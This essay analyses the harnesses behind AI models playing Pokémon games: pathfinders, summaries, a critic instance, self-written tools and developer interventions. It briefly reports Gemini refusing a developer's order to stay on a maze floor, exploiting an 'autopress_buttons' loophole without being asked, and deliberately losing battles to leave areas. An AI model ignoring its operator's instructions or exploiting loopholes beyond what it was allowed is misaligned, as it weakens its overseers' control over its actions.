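In the second run, Gemini also got through the Seafoam Islands, an optional cave with five floors. The player has to push boulders through holes from one floor to another until they block a current that prevents surfing. Google considers it probably the hardest dungeon in the game.

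### When a program does the search

Zhang used a language model to find routes, which ordinary code does very well. A breadth-first search over a few hundred squares takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, doesn't miscount, and gives a correct route if the map is correct.

Other harnesses took this approach. Claude's navigator moved the character to any valid square that Claude picked from the grid on the screenshot. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes an "autopathing" tool that can move the character to any known coordinates on the map. Karten and colleagues include A* search in the hand-built harness they use as a strong baseline. A* adds the number of moves so far to an estimate of the distance left, and tries the squares with the lowest totals first. It usually examines fewer squares than breadth-first search. On the grid above, it would examine nearly as many, because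 the estimate favors squares that lead straight to the wall.

| Harness | What works out the route | Where it can send the character |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | A program | Squares on the current screen |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon, 2025 | A second Gemini, by reasoning | Explored squares, including distant ones |
| Open-source scaffold | A program | Known coordinates on the map |
| Karten and colleagues' hand-built harness | A program, using A* | Not stated |

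A program can use only the rules its author has written into it. It needs separate rules for spinners, ledges that the character can jump down but not climb, and water that he can cross only if a Pokémon knows Surf. A language model can read a description of these rules and apply them without new code, though it may misapply them.

A search program also shifts the credit for the route to the harness, because the model only picks the destination.

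The open-source scaffold also has a separate tool for places the character hasn't explored yet. It calls another model, which explores using roughly a depth-first search, following one branch to its end before going back to try the next. This model's instructions include talking to characters and leaving maps, but not the main model's goal. Leaving out the goal might protect it from topological traps, since it can't head towards a goal it hasn't been given. The developer doesn't give this reason, though, and reports only that all the tools together help "somewhat".

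### Which tools o3 and GPT-5 had

Both OpenAI models evidently had some kind of map, but that doesn't show whether the model or a program worked out the routes.

Early in its run, o3 was probably planning its own routes, or at least not using any tool that could do it. The best evidence is viewers' complaints from that period in the *Livestream* thread. One had watched it move back and forth, six steps left and right, for five minutes. Another joked that a 10-year-old "wouldn't bump into the same wall for 10 minutes". A working search program with a correct map wouldn't normally cause that. Viewers also complained that o3 kept inverting the map and was "constantly route-planning to its own detriment". One user described a turn as producing a single button press. Verron could have added a pathfinding tool later in the run.

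*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the harness in which GPT-5.1 finished Crystal as "fairly minimal". A footnote on what makes such harnesses work lists the minimap, an "LLM-reasoning-powered navigator" and the ability to place markers on the map. If the footnote covers Verron's harness as well as Zhang's, a model worked out the routes on both streams. But it doesn't name a stream, and the navigator could just be Zhang's pathfinder. Clad3815's later FireRed code can't show whether a model worked out the routes in Red.

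GPT-5's step count on Red is a greater achievement if the model had to plan every turn in the path than if the harness walked the character to distant squares.

### Is the map cheating?

Some viewers thought giving Gemini a map was cheating. Zhang called the question subjective but didn't consider the map cheating. He argued that people naturally build mental maps as they play, and that the minimap made up for language models not yet being able to do this on their own.

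The comparison is fair up to a point. A person who has walked through a cave once usually has some idea of its layout, while a model whose earlier messages have been replaced by a summary may have none. But the harness's map was better than most people's memory because it stored exact positions and counted visits. The harness also drew the map for Gemini, whereas a person sketching one on paper has to notice what belongs on it and keep it up to date.

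Developers don't agree on whether a map counts as extra help. Karten and colleagues include the picture, the buttons and a text map in what they call a minimal interface. Their code also has a stricter vision-only setting, without map information or pathfinding, and a separate option that turns on map building.

A reader of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* objected that Gemini had a better pathfinder. Claude's navigator could reach only squares on the screen, so Claude had to work out for itself that it needed to go around a wall instead of through it, which the reader considered extremely difficult for both models. Gemini's pathfinder avoided this problem because it could travel to a square halfway across the map. It was not allowed to enter unexplored squares, but on a return visit it could probably cross a maze in one or two turns, while Claude might take all day. The reader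 thought this also helped Gemini stick to its plans, since a model that spends all day in a maze forgets why it entered.

Bradshaw had concluded nearly the opposite, that Claude arguably had the better tool. His reason was that it reliably moved the character to any valid square Claude chose, while Gemini mostly found its own way. Claude's tool was more dependable over short distances, but Gemini's could plan much longer routes, which matters more in a topological trap because the detour often runs off the screen.

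The reader argued less convincingly that using a second Gemini was "not a major handicap" because its prompt gave the exact algorithm. According to Google, the prompt did not specify one. More importantly, 2.5 Flash often failed in the same harness, so the instructions were not enough to find a route and 2.5 Pro was contributing real skill.

But the objection still holds when comparing the streams. The Gemini instance playing the game could ask for a long route and get one, and Claude could not. Even a much newer Claude model took thousands of steps to get around obstacles. So some of Gemini's lead in 2025 probably came from the pathfinder, though nobody measured how much. The advantage would have been smallest on Gemini's first trip through an area, when it still had to find the way.

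Zhang's defence was also about what models could not do "yet", so it would not apply to Claude Fable 5, which needed no map according to the announcement qingze quotes.

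## Summaries, goals, notes and tools the model wrote for itself

The explored-area map recorded where Gemini had been, but not what a townsperson had said, which plans had failed, or why Gemini had gone into a cave. Gemini could use such facts only while they were in its context, and a playthrough produces far more text than a context can hold.

### Why the whole game does not fit

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts up to a million tokens of input. If each turn added 1,000 tokens of new game data and Gemini's reply, the record would reach that limit after 1,000 turns. The June run on Blue took 36,801 turns.

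Cost becomes a problem even sooner, because the harness must resend the whole record every turn. At 1,000 new tokens per turn, the first 1,000 turns would use about 500 million input tokens. Clearing the record every 100 turns would cut that to about 50 million. Zhang gives this saving as his reason for summarising in *Gemini Plays Pokemon*.

Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MRCR-V2, in which a model must find the right passage among several similar ones in a long text. Gemini averaged 58% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and scored 16.4% on texts of a million tokens.

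When the context in Pokémon grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts. It is plausible, because a language model learns to continue text, and after 300 turns of pressing Up against a wall, the most likely continuation is another Up. But the mazes themselves may explain some of the repetition. The text map of a large cave can take up tens of thousands of tokens, so the longest contexts probably occurred in the mazes where Gemini was most likely to go in circles anyway.

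### Summaries and goals in the Blue runs

Every 100 turns, a summary replaced Gemini's messages and stayed in the context. Every 1,000 turns, the agent compressed these summaries. At those rates, the June run produced about 368 summaries and 36 compressions.

Gemini also kept a list of goals, which it could change at any time. Three were ranked as primary, secondary and tertiary, and others covered contingency plans, preparation, exploration and the make-up of the team. Midway through the game, for example, the primary goal might be to win the next badge, the secondary goal to cross a cave, and the tertiary goal to learn a move for that cave.

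Every turn, the harness gave Gemini a fresh copy of much of what it needed: the character's position, party and map. A bad summary could not corrupt this information. The summaries and goals mattered for keeping track of conversations, failed attempts and the reasons behind a plan.

The model's summaries, goals and notes could keep it on one plan for a long time. In one run, Gemini lost to Misty, the second gym leader, who uses Water-type Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water types, by about 25 levels in total. At 30 to 40 seconds per turn, that is between 2,000 and 3,000 turns, so the agent would have replaced its messages more than 20 times before it won the rematch.

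Keeping a record of failures was useful too. When Gemini got trapped on Cycling Road, it tried walking out, using an Escape Rope and using the move Dig, but none of them worked. After four hours it tried Fly, a move that carries the player to a town he has already visited. Gemini must have written several summaries in that time. If they had left out the failed attempts, it might have kept trying the rope.

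Google describes Gemini's persistence as "remarkable long-term task coherence". Some of that coherence came from the harness, which showed the model its goals again every turn.

### One fact over 2,000 turns

An aide in the game gives the player the item for Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, once the player has caught 10 kinds of Pokémon. In this hypothetical example, Gemini meets him too early and reaches a dark cave 2,000 turns later. The table uses the real schedule, but the turn numbers and wording are invented.

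| Turn | What the context contains about Flash |
|---|---|
| 12,040 | The aide's own words, including the condition, and the name of the place where he stands |
| 12,100, first summary | "Aide on Route 2 gives Flash for 10 species. I have 7." |
| 13,000, first compression | "Need 10 Pokémon for Flash." |
| 14,000, second compression | "Catch more Pokémon to get Flash." |
| 14,040 | The same line, which Gemini reads at the entrance to the cave |

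All of these lines are true, but the last is nearly useless because it leaves Gemini without the aide's location or the number of Pokémon he wants. The version from turn 13,000 had already lost the word "species", so a player who read it might catch ten Pokémon of the same species.

The fact could also be lost in the first summary. If Gemini fought a gym leader in the same 100 turns, the summary might cover the battle and leave out the aide, because nothing at turn 12,100 indicates that a dark cave is coming.

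A summary that distorts information is worse than one that loses it. Suppose that at turn 12,060 Gemini reasons that the aide probably wants to see a full party of six. If the summary drops "probably", it records a guess as a fact. The aide's own words are gone after turn 12,100, so Gemini can check only by walking back and talking to him again, and it has no reason to do that if it treats the guess as fact.

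By turn 14,040 the fact has been through three rewrites. Assuming, purely for illustration, that each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping it intact, it would survive all three about 86% of the time. If every compression rewrites all the older text, a fact from the start of the June run would go through 37 rewrites by the end and survive about 15% of the time. A fact connected to a current goal should do better than average, because the goal list holds a second copy and makes Gemini more likely to keep the first.

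Gemini completed this errand in its first run. It caught 10 kinds of Pokémon, went back to find the aide, swapped a Pikachu into its party and taught it Flash. This is some evidence that the memory system worked. But Gemini's training data also included text about Pokémon, and Google does not say whether Gemini's information about the aide's offer came from the game or from training.

### Guidance Gemini

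Guidance Gemini critiqued the playing instance, which needed someone else to point out its false beliefs. Guidance Gemini received the same context and was instructed to flag hallucinations as well as bad play. According to Zhang, it reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns, so it covered most actions four times.

Guidance Gemini also wrote what Zhang called a "Walkthrough", which drew on Gemini's training data to suggest what to do next. Zhang had early on considered supplying an external guide but decided against it to keep things fair. He warned viewers that the Walkthrough was often wrong or incomplete.

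A critic could plausibly help somewhat, even if it is the same model as the player. The playing instance has to choose a button every turn, which draws its attention to the current screen. An instance that only reviews 100 actions is more likely to notice that the character has entered the same house six times. Google says Guidance Gemini was there to catch such mistakes, but gives no example of one it caught.

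Google says that Guidance Gemini made some mistakes worse. Gemini's fixations on false ideas were "not an uncommon occurrence", and they came partly from its goals and partly from Guidance Gemini. A critic with the same training and context would be expected to have this effect. If Gemini got a detail from another Pokémon game wrong, the critic was likely to get it wrong too. The critic also read Gemini's goals before it wrote, including any false claims in them. If it repeated such a claim, that was very weak evidence that the claim was true, but the playing instance then had another text containing it.

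Neither Zhang nor Google reports a run without Guidance Gemini, so it is unclear whether it helped on balance. Hershey's stream had a similar helper, "Critic Claude", which regularly analysed the main Claude's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, this critic, some general advice and the limits on memory files had been removed from the harness by the time Claude finished the game. A discussion there treats the removals as weakening the harness. A newer model could evidently win without a critic, but Gemini 2.5 Pro might still have needed one.

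### Context poisoning and the "black-out" strategy

Google calls it context poisoning when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, especially the goals and the summary.

Suppose a guard blocks the road, and Gemini guesses that he wants a certain item. It makes finding the item its primary goal, and in its next summary it describes the search as its main activity. Guidance Gemini reads the goal and the summary, and suggests where to look. The guess is now in the goal, the summary and the advice, and isn't labelled as a guess in any of them. If Gemini gives up the goal, it will read the summary on the next turn and may well set the goal again.

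Failure doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Gemini spent many hours looking for an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. A player who is certain the item exists will take an empty room to mean only that it must be in another room. At another point, Gemini planned to enter a house and come out again in the hope that a guard would move. The idea had some basis, because Pokémon games do sometimes move characters while the player is indoors. But Gemini kept repeating such ideas long after it should have been clear that they didn't work.

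Poisoning could also lead Gemini to lose on purpose. When every Pokémon in the party faints, the player "blacks out". The game takes half his money and sends him to a Pokémon Center, where his team recovers. Gemini sometimes used this to get out of an area instead of trying to leave on foot.

Google doesn't trace how a poisoned context produced this strategy, but the summary probably described the exit as blocked, which would make blacking out a sensible way to leave. Blacking out also works. It puts Gemini outside with a healthy team, so the plan appears to have succeeded and nothing reveals that the exit was open. The lost money can cause trouble later. The Safari Zone charges 500 of the game's currency per visit, so the 17 attempts in Gemini's first run cost 8,500, and a player who runs out of money there may be unable to continue.

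### What o3 and GPT-5 saved

On Verron's stream, the model could decide for itself to save something to its memory. How this worked is mostly a matter of inference.

Users in the *Livestream* thread estimated the stored input at about 45,000 tokens per turn early in the run and 40,000 after 3,000 turns. If the harness had kept every reply, at 1,500 tokens each, the replies alone would have come to 4.5 million tokens. So it must have been dropping or condensing old messages, much as Zhang's did, and o3 could keep information for longer only by writing it to its memory.

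One user dismissed the notes o3 saved as "a few simplistic 'memory logs'". He thought a chronological list of events was the worst way to help a model learn from experience. He wanted lists of conversations and of important places such as healing centres, and hadn't seen o3 keep any. If he was right, the notes might record that o3 healed its team and then went north, but not where to find the Pokémon Center again. However, he was judging from the stream's display, which may not have shown everything.

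Even less is documented about GPT-5's notes. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Speedruns Pokémon* reports that the model "journals" and critiques its own mistakes, which could refer to the memory tool or just to the reasoning that viewers could read on the screen. Neither this article nor the forum thread quotes a saved note or explains when the harness showed the notes to the model again. The harness could have included all the notes in every request, or supplied them only when the model requested them. The second design is less reliable because a model that has forgotten something may not request the note about it.

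*Research Notes* describes a small experiment from the same spring with a simple note-taking tool, which let the models attach permanent labels to map coordinates. The harness printed each label on the screenshot and repeated it in the text. The benefits were "immediate but marginal". For instance, a model that got lost trying to enter a Pokémon Center no longer forgot that it had already seen the building, but it still had to find its way in.

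### The notepad and the tools Gemini made

In June 2025, Zhang's list of tentative plans still included "allow Gemini to write down notes for important stuff?" Google already thought it plausible that Gemini could create tools without a human, because the model had written most of the prompts for its two helpers.

Zhang tried this on Yellow Legacy, and later on Crystal. As Karten and colleagues describe, he took away the pathfinder and the boulder helper he had built for Blue and gave Gemini general-purpose tools:

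- a notepad it could edit;
- `define_agent`, which created a new helper with instructions that Gemini wrote;
- `run_code`, which ran programs that Gemini wrote;
- a way to save its own tools and use them again.

Gemini built its own pathfinders and battle advisers. A setting called `autopress_buttons` let a saved tool press buttons directly, and Gemini used this loophole, without being asked, to build a general tool for sending a whole sequence of presses.

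Gemini edited its helpers throughout the Yellow Legacy run, and most of the edits were to a few components for navigation and battle. The best-recorded edits are those to its battle strategist during the attempts on the Elite Four. Karten and colleagues extracted 14 versions of the strategist's instructions, dating from turn 138,119 to turn 160,511. The first was a long chain of checks that could each veto a move. Four versions date from a span of 12 turns, in which Gemini added a rule about level differences, pruned the chart, merged the vetoes and then fell back to a minimal version. It built the instructions up again over the next 20,000 turns. At turn 156,631 it reorganised them around a "master" helper that passed each decision to five named checks.

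It is unclear how much these rewrites contributed to the eventual victory. Gemini had about 20 attempts at most of the Elite Four before it beat the Champion. (The counts are 18 attempts at Lorelei and 20 at Bruno, which is odd because the player has to beat Lorelei to reach Bruno.) The party gains experience from every fight, and a lucky win becomes more likely with that many attempts. Karten and colleagues measure how complicated the instructions were, but not how good they were. They cite the finished games as evidence of quality, but finishing a game also depends on other factors, such as experience and luck.

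In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini used the notepad to work on a puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground, where switches open and close doors. It wrote a truth table listing the combinations of switches and what each combination does. This was a good use of the notepad, but the puzzle still took days because Gemini had skipped a post-battle conversation that contained the missing hint.

Gemini's notes could also hold a plan. In the last fight of Crystal, against Red, Gemini 3 Pro used a multi-stage strategy it had named "Operation Zombie Phoenix". The battle lasted seven hours, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. A name is useful in a battle that long because the model can refer to all the plan's stages with one short phrase in a summary.

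### The tool that never ran

This system failed most clearly on 29 August 2025, when the Yellow Legacy run stalled for three and a half hours. The stall came around turn 172,000, well after the last version of the battle strategist, so the run had probably continued after the win.

Gemini tried to use Fly to reach the Power Plant, which the player can't fly to. It kept overshooting its choice in a menu, so it deleted an old menu tool and wrote a new one, `fly_menu_navigator`. It also added a rule to its permanent memory that it must use this tool "as intended and trust its output".

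To run the tool, Gemini had to put "tool" in the part of its reply that listed the buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead, because it had worked out that it needed to scroll down. The harness ignored the tool and pressed Down. Gemini mistook this for the tool's output and sent exactly the same reply 842 times.

During the loop, Gemini's reasoning included a self-assessment with an item on untested assumptions and confirmation bias. Gemini wrote that it was "mindful of confirmation bias", then pressed Down again. The loop lasted 1,003 turns and ended when Gemini noticed that the cursor was back at Lavender Town, where it had started, and concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list. The list has only about a dozen places, so the cursor must have already passed Lavender Town dozens of times, unless many of the presses failed to register.

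This is context poisoning again, but now Gemini had written the false belief into its memory as a rule. In the Blue runs, the next compression might have made such an entry vaguer, whereas permanent notes preserve false entries as well as true ones.

Karten and colleagues found that Gemini made most of its new tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting an obstacle. After 500 turns it stopped making them and went back to repeating itself. This resembles what Google saw in long contexts on Blue, although here Gemini could also have run out of new approaches.

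Writing notes and using them turned out to be separate skills. In their own 2026 experiments, in which the harness also improved itself, Karten and colleagues showed the model the titles of all stored memories every turn and let it request the full text of any of them. The model never referred to most of them. It also left most of its saved routines unused and relied almost entirely on a small set.

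### Who gets the credit for the notes

Anthropic has described how two of its models used the same kind of memory folder, in an account summarised by qingze. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was stuck in the second town. It had treated its memory as a transcript and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, the much newer Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories. Since the folder was no different, the better notes came from the better model. But the notes were not necessarily the reason it won more badges, because Opus 4.6 probably also saw the screen better and planned better, and a model that makes progress has more worth writing down.

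In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the context as it filled up. The model and the games were the same, so the whole gain came from how the harness handled memory. It is hard to say how much of this gain would carry over to Pokémon, because models have already learned a good deal about the game in training.

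It is reasonable to credit the harness with saving notes and showing them to the model again, and the model with choosing what to write. The harness did more in the Blue runs, where it also controlled when to summarise and always supplied the goals. On Yellow Legacy and Crystal, more of the work was the model's, including writing its own tools.

When a model writes its own notes and tools, it is harder to separate the model's effect from the harness's. On Pokémon Crystal, Zhang started Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with the same harness, but after a few thousand turns each was using different notes and tools that it had written itself. The difference in their results is still a fair comparison of the models if good note-taking counts as part of a model's ability. To measure how much the notes helped, Zhang would have had to give one model's notes to the other.

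Karten and colleagues came close to this in 2026 by starting new runs with the notes and tools from an earlier successful run of the same system. In Mt. Moon, the agents given this memory consulted it actively, while those that started with an empty one wrote many notes but rarely reread them.

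## What the developers changed while the games were running

Gemini revised its own tools as it played Yellow Legacy. In the first Blue run, Zhang watched the stream and changed the harness when Gemini had trouble. A developer intervention is a change that a person makes to the prompts, tools or instructions during a playthrough, and it matters to any claim that the model finished the game alone.

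### Four kinds of intervention

A bug repair fixes the software between the model and the game. If the harness presses Down when the model answers "Up", fixing that gives the model only what it should already have had, so the win is still the model's. Some repairs, such as Zhang's correction of the stream's timer, don't affect the game at all. But it isn't always obvious what to repair. The harness's delay between button presses helped trap Gemini on Cycling Road, so Zhang could reasonably have shortened it. Gemini would then not have needed to think of using Fly to escape, which Google counts among the model's most impressive pieces of reasoning.

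A general prompt change adds advice that applies throughout the game. Zhang once edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes across several maps, such as the floors of a building, because he had noticed it hallucinating. Gemini still had to find every route, but it had help from a person who had diagnosed its weakness. Some general advice was quite detailed. According to one viewer, the prompt eventually included an instruction to use Surf if a long route crossed water.

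When a developer adds a tool, the claim becomes that the model finished the game with that tool. On the Gemini stream, the model still did the helpers' reasoning, but Zhang decided which problems needed a helper, and when.

A specific hint gives away part of the solution, so the model can get credit only for the rest. It is hard to say how much a hint helped, because nobody can find out how long the model would have taken without it.

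When developers intervene to help a stuck model, they also let it know that it is stuck. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* suggests that this may be harder for a model to work out than people think, and Gemini's 842 identical replies on Yellow Legacy support that. Even mild advice can therefore help a lot if it arrives at the right moment.

### The first Gemini run

In an early notice quoted in Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI is being trained by playing Pokemon*, Zhang told viewers of the experimental stream to expect offline periods and "potential full resets". Google's account treats the playthrough from 28 March to 2 May 2025 as a single run, so he apparently never needed a full reset.

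| Date in 2025 | What Zhang did | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 21 April | Edited the prompt to discourage planning across maps | General prompt change | Not reported |
| Probably shortly before 14 April | Ordered Gemini to stay on floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze | Specific hint | Gemini refused and left the floor |
| 14 April | Added the pathfinder | New tool | Gemini solved the B3F maze |
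| Probably between 14 and 21 April | Told Gemini to talk to a Rocket Grunt twice to get the Lift Key | Specific hint | Gemini could unlock the lift |
| Late April or the first days of May | Added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road | New tool | Gemini finished the game on 2 May |

Only the pathfinder has an exact date. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* appeared no later than 21 April and mentions the prompt edit and both hints, so those changes had been made by then. The order to stay on B3F probably came before Gemini had a tool that could solve the maze. The grunt with the Lift Key is one floor below, so Gemini probably needed that hint after getting through the maze. The boulder helper must have come late in the run, because Victory Road is the last cave before the Elite Four.

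The Lift Key hint covered a step Gemini could not skip. The key unlocks the lift to Giovanni, the gang's leader, and in Blue the grunt doesn't give it up until the player has spoken to him twice. Zhang describes this as a bug that the game's makers fixed in Yellow. That is a good reason not to hold the problem against Gemini, since talking again to someone who seems to have nothing more to say isn't a very interesting test of reasoning. But Zhang told Gemini how to get around the bug instead of fixing it, and human players of Blue have to work that out for themselves.

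The order about B3F didn't give Gemini the route, but it did reveal that the solution was on that floor. That is useful in a maze where the right path starts by going the wrong way, because a player who is getting nowhere will wonder whether to look elsewhere. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the order did little for its progress, and the pathfinder eventually got it through the maze.

The developers added the pathfinder on 14 April, about halfway through the first run. The run had started 17 days, or roughly 400 hours, earlier, on 28 March, and the stream's clock ran almost without a break until the finish at 813 hours. Gemini had the pathfinder for the whole of the second run.

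The table is probably far from complete. Zhang published no log of his changes, and nobody recorded when he added features such as the visit counter. Bradshaw noted that the information drawn on Gemini's screenshots had been changing from week to week, and wrote that this tainted the test. Karten and colleagues, who include Zhang, write that the project grew step by step from an interface of screenshots and buttons into a system of several agents, which suggests many more than five changes.

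### Zhang's defence and the reply to it

On his page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang wrote that his interventions weren't cheating. He said the first run was a development run and that his interventions improved Gemini's general decision-making and reasoning. He gave it no walkthrough and no direct instructions for areas such as Mt. Moon. He also pointed out that Claude Plays Pokémon had gone through similar refinements before it went live, so viewers of his stream were seeing work that other developers did in private.

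Zhang's account of the hints became a little more candid over time. In April, his page described the Lift Key advice as the only thing that came "even close" to a specific hint. By June, he was calling it "the only exception". Neither version mentions the order to stay on B3F, which was a direct instruction about a particular place. He may have left it out because Gemini ignored it, but a list of interventions should include the ones that failed.

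*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude's harness also changed fairly often. For Opus 4.7, the version that beat the game in May 2026, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. According to the write-up, the zoom tool was very likely connected to the trouble earlier versions had seeing the switches in Victory Road.

A developer who tunes a harness before a run has to guess which obstacles will cause trouble, while one who tunes it during the run can wait until the model gets stuck and build a tool for exactly that obstacle. If the model then succeeds, its success is weaker evidence of how it would handle an obstacle that nobody had prepared it for.

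Suppose, for illustration, that a game has 20 serious obstacles and a model has a 90% chance of getting past each one without help. If the harness stays fixed, the model will get past all 20 about 12% of the time. A weaker model with a 70% chance at each obstacle will do so less than once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose that a developer steps in whenever a model gets stuck and always finds a fix. Both models then finish every time and differ only in how many interventions they need, an average of two for the stronger model and six for the weaker one. The number of interventions in the first Gemini run, however, is missing.

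Karten and colleagues describe much the same process, but as a method rather than a criticism. A person watched the stream, read what Gemini had done and rewrote the harness. Their automated version looks for signs of failure, such as walking in loops or making no progress on a goal, then edits the prompt, helpers, skills and memory. They write that people edited the system prompt and built-in functions by hand in the "GPP runs" (Gemini Plays Pokémon). That term isn't limited to Blue, so people may also have edited the prompt during Yellow Legacy and Crystal, where Gemini was making its own tools.

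The criticism applies more to some tools than to others. Zhang may have added the pathfinder because of one maze, but a player needs to find routes throughout the game, and Gemini later used it on Route 13 and in the Safari Zone. The boulder helper is easier to object to because Zhang added it for two particular puzzles and it had no use in most of the game. That makes it hard to call the helper an improvement in general decision-making.

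Some evidence suggests, though, that even the boulder helper wasn't fitted too closely to Victory Road. Gemini never entered the Seafoam Islands, the optional boulder cave, in the first run, so Zhang could not have built the helper in response to a failure there. In the second run Gemini went through the cave, and Google lists its puzzles among those the helpers solved. This was the closest the two Blue runs came to a test on unfamiliar puzzles.

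A tool can also look decisive without being necessary. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without zooming in, so the zoom tool, which seemed meant for them, wasn't what got Claude through. It did help Claude read the arrows on the spinner tiles in the Rocket Hideout. We therefore can't tell from a list of interventions which ones were necessary without removing them one at a time and letting the model play again.

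### The second run and its promise

For his second run, Zhang stopped intervening. He promised to step in only if a limitation in the system left Gemini "hard-stuck", and warned that he might wait weeks before deciding that it was. He would then improve the system and restart the game. After Gemini's first win, he had let viewers in the Twitch chat interact with it, with a rule against hints, but he removed that feature for the new run.

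The promise carries weight because Zhang committed to restarting if he changed the harness, so any run that reached the end must have used the same harness throughout. The rule would still let a developer keep restarting until a lucky run came along, but there is no sign that Zhang did this. The only reset he reports was on 22 May, to match the Claude stream.

His description of that reset is slightly confusing, because he says that the new run was identical to the abandoned one except for "minor harness improvements", and then that there were no changes to prompts or tooling. Perhaps he made a few small repairs during the restart and changed nothing afterwards. In any case, the harness differed slightly from the one that had finished the first run. Google reports that the second run's prompt included an instruction for Gemini to play as someone new to the game.

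Google calls the second run "fully autonomous", and the published accounts don't contradict that. The evidence is mostly statements by the people involved. Viewers could watch every button press, but they couldn't have seen a change to the prompt unless Gemini's output mentioned it.

"Autonomous" also describes only the run itself. The harness was fixed during the run, but it already included tools that Zhang had developed from what he learned while watching Gemini fail at the same game, Blue.

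### Why the second run was faster

The second run took half as many hours as the first. Several things had changed besides the end of the interventions.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
| Pathfinder | From about halfway | From the start |
| Boulder helper | From partway through Victory Road | From the start |
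| Prompt | Gemini free to use what it knew about the game | Gemini told to play as a newcomer |
| Starting Pokémon | Squirtle | Squirtle |
| Route to Cinnabar Island | South by sea from Pallet Town | Through the Seafoam Islands |
| Attempts to get Surf and Strength in the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Hours to finish | 813 | 406.5 |

The most important result of the second run is that one version of the harness could take Gemini from the first bedroom to the Hall of Fame. Zhang started that run with everything in place, so a single success is enough to prove this, and the proof doesn't depend on the halving. When a harness changes during a run, it may be that no single version could have finished the game. An edit that helps in Victory Road could make the model worse in Mt. Moon, and nobody would notice because the model has already left Mt. Moon.

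The 406.5 hours saved are much harder to explain. Gemini must have spent some of them in the first run stuck on problems for which it later had a tool. The newer version of the model may have saved some too. To separate the two effects, Zhang would have needed to run the March version in the finished harness or the May version in the unfinished one, and there is no record of either.

Google thinks the newcomer prompt prevented some false beliefs carried over from other Pokémon games, one of which had delayed Gemini by many hours. But the prompt may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

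Other differences slowed the second run. Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, which it had avoided in the first run, and its team was less overtrained when it reached the Elite Four. According to one viewer, after losing there it spent many hours solving Victory Road again when it could have flown straight back. On the same route and with a stronger team, the second run might have taken well under half as long as the first. So the harness and the newer model together could have improved Gemini's play by more than the total times suggest, unless it got lucky elsewhere in the second run.

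With only one run of each kind, luck is a plausible explanation for the drop from 17 Safari Zone attempts to 5. Suppose nothing had improved and every attempt in both runs had a one-in-eleven chance of success, as two successes in 22 attempts would suggest. The chance of succeeding within 5 attempts would be 1 − (10/11)⁵, or about 38%, and the chance of needing at least 17 would be (10/11)¹⁶, or about 22%. Multiplying these, and doubling the result because either run could have been the lucky one, gives about a 16% chance of a gap at least this wide without any improvement.

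This calculation is too simple. Gemini's map of the Safari Zone filled in as it explored, so later attempts should have been easier than earlier ones, and a full bag, which has little to do with navigation, spoiled one attempt in the first run. The calculation still shows why two runs are too few to measure an improvement in a single area. Totals for the whole game are somewhat more reliable because good and bad luck in different places partly cancel out. But a few long delays can dominate a playthrough, and nobody knows how much the total would vary if Gemini played again with the same model and harness.

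The halving is good evidence that the complete package of May 2025 worked better than the mixture of packages Gemini had used in March and April. We can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the pathfinder, the model or the prompt.

### What changed on the OpenAI stream

Verron's interventions, if he made any, are much harder to trace. The o3 stream began on 27 May 2025, according to Dexerto's *OpenAI is playing Pokemon Red live on Twitch*. The *Livestream* thread mentions only a few changes to the display during the run, which made steps and progress clearer to viewers. Neither the thread nor Popverse's *There's an AI currently playing Pokémon Red on Twitch* mentions a restart, hint or new tool. The Popverse article describes o3 struggling in Rock Tunnel with three badges after almost 150 hours.

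The progress figures at least fit a single unbroken run. One viewer counted about 388 hours for the whole playthrough of 18,184 steps, or about 47 steps an hour. At that pace, o3 would have taken about 7,000 steps by the time of the Popverse article. Mein-MMO says that it needed more than 10,000 for four badges, so three badges at 7,000 is about right. If Verron had restarted the game and reset the counter in between, the figures would probably not fit so well.

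o3 took more than 10,000 steps to earn its first four badges, so it must have completed the rest of the game in about 8,000 or fewer. The simpler explanation is that the second half of the game takes fewer steps, perhaps because the player has a strong team and can fly between towns. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, taking 3,985 steps for its first four badges and only 2,485 for everything after them. Still, the step counts can't rule out that Verron improved the harness partway through, for example by adding a hint or a new tool.

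Reports conflict on how long the GPT-5 run took. Mein-MMO wrote that the stream had already lasted more than seven days when GPT-5 had four badges, but others reported that it finished the whole game in just under a week. GPT-5 might have restarted, or Mein-MMO might have counted time when the stream was online but the run had not begun. The second explanation seems more likely because nobody mentions a restart.

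This lack of recorded interventions is weak evidence that there were none. Most of what is known about Zhang's changes comes from his own page and from Bradshaw's article about the harness. Without those sources, the first Gemini run would appear to have had almost as few interventions as o3's.

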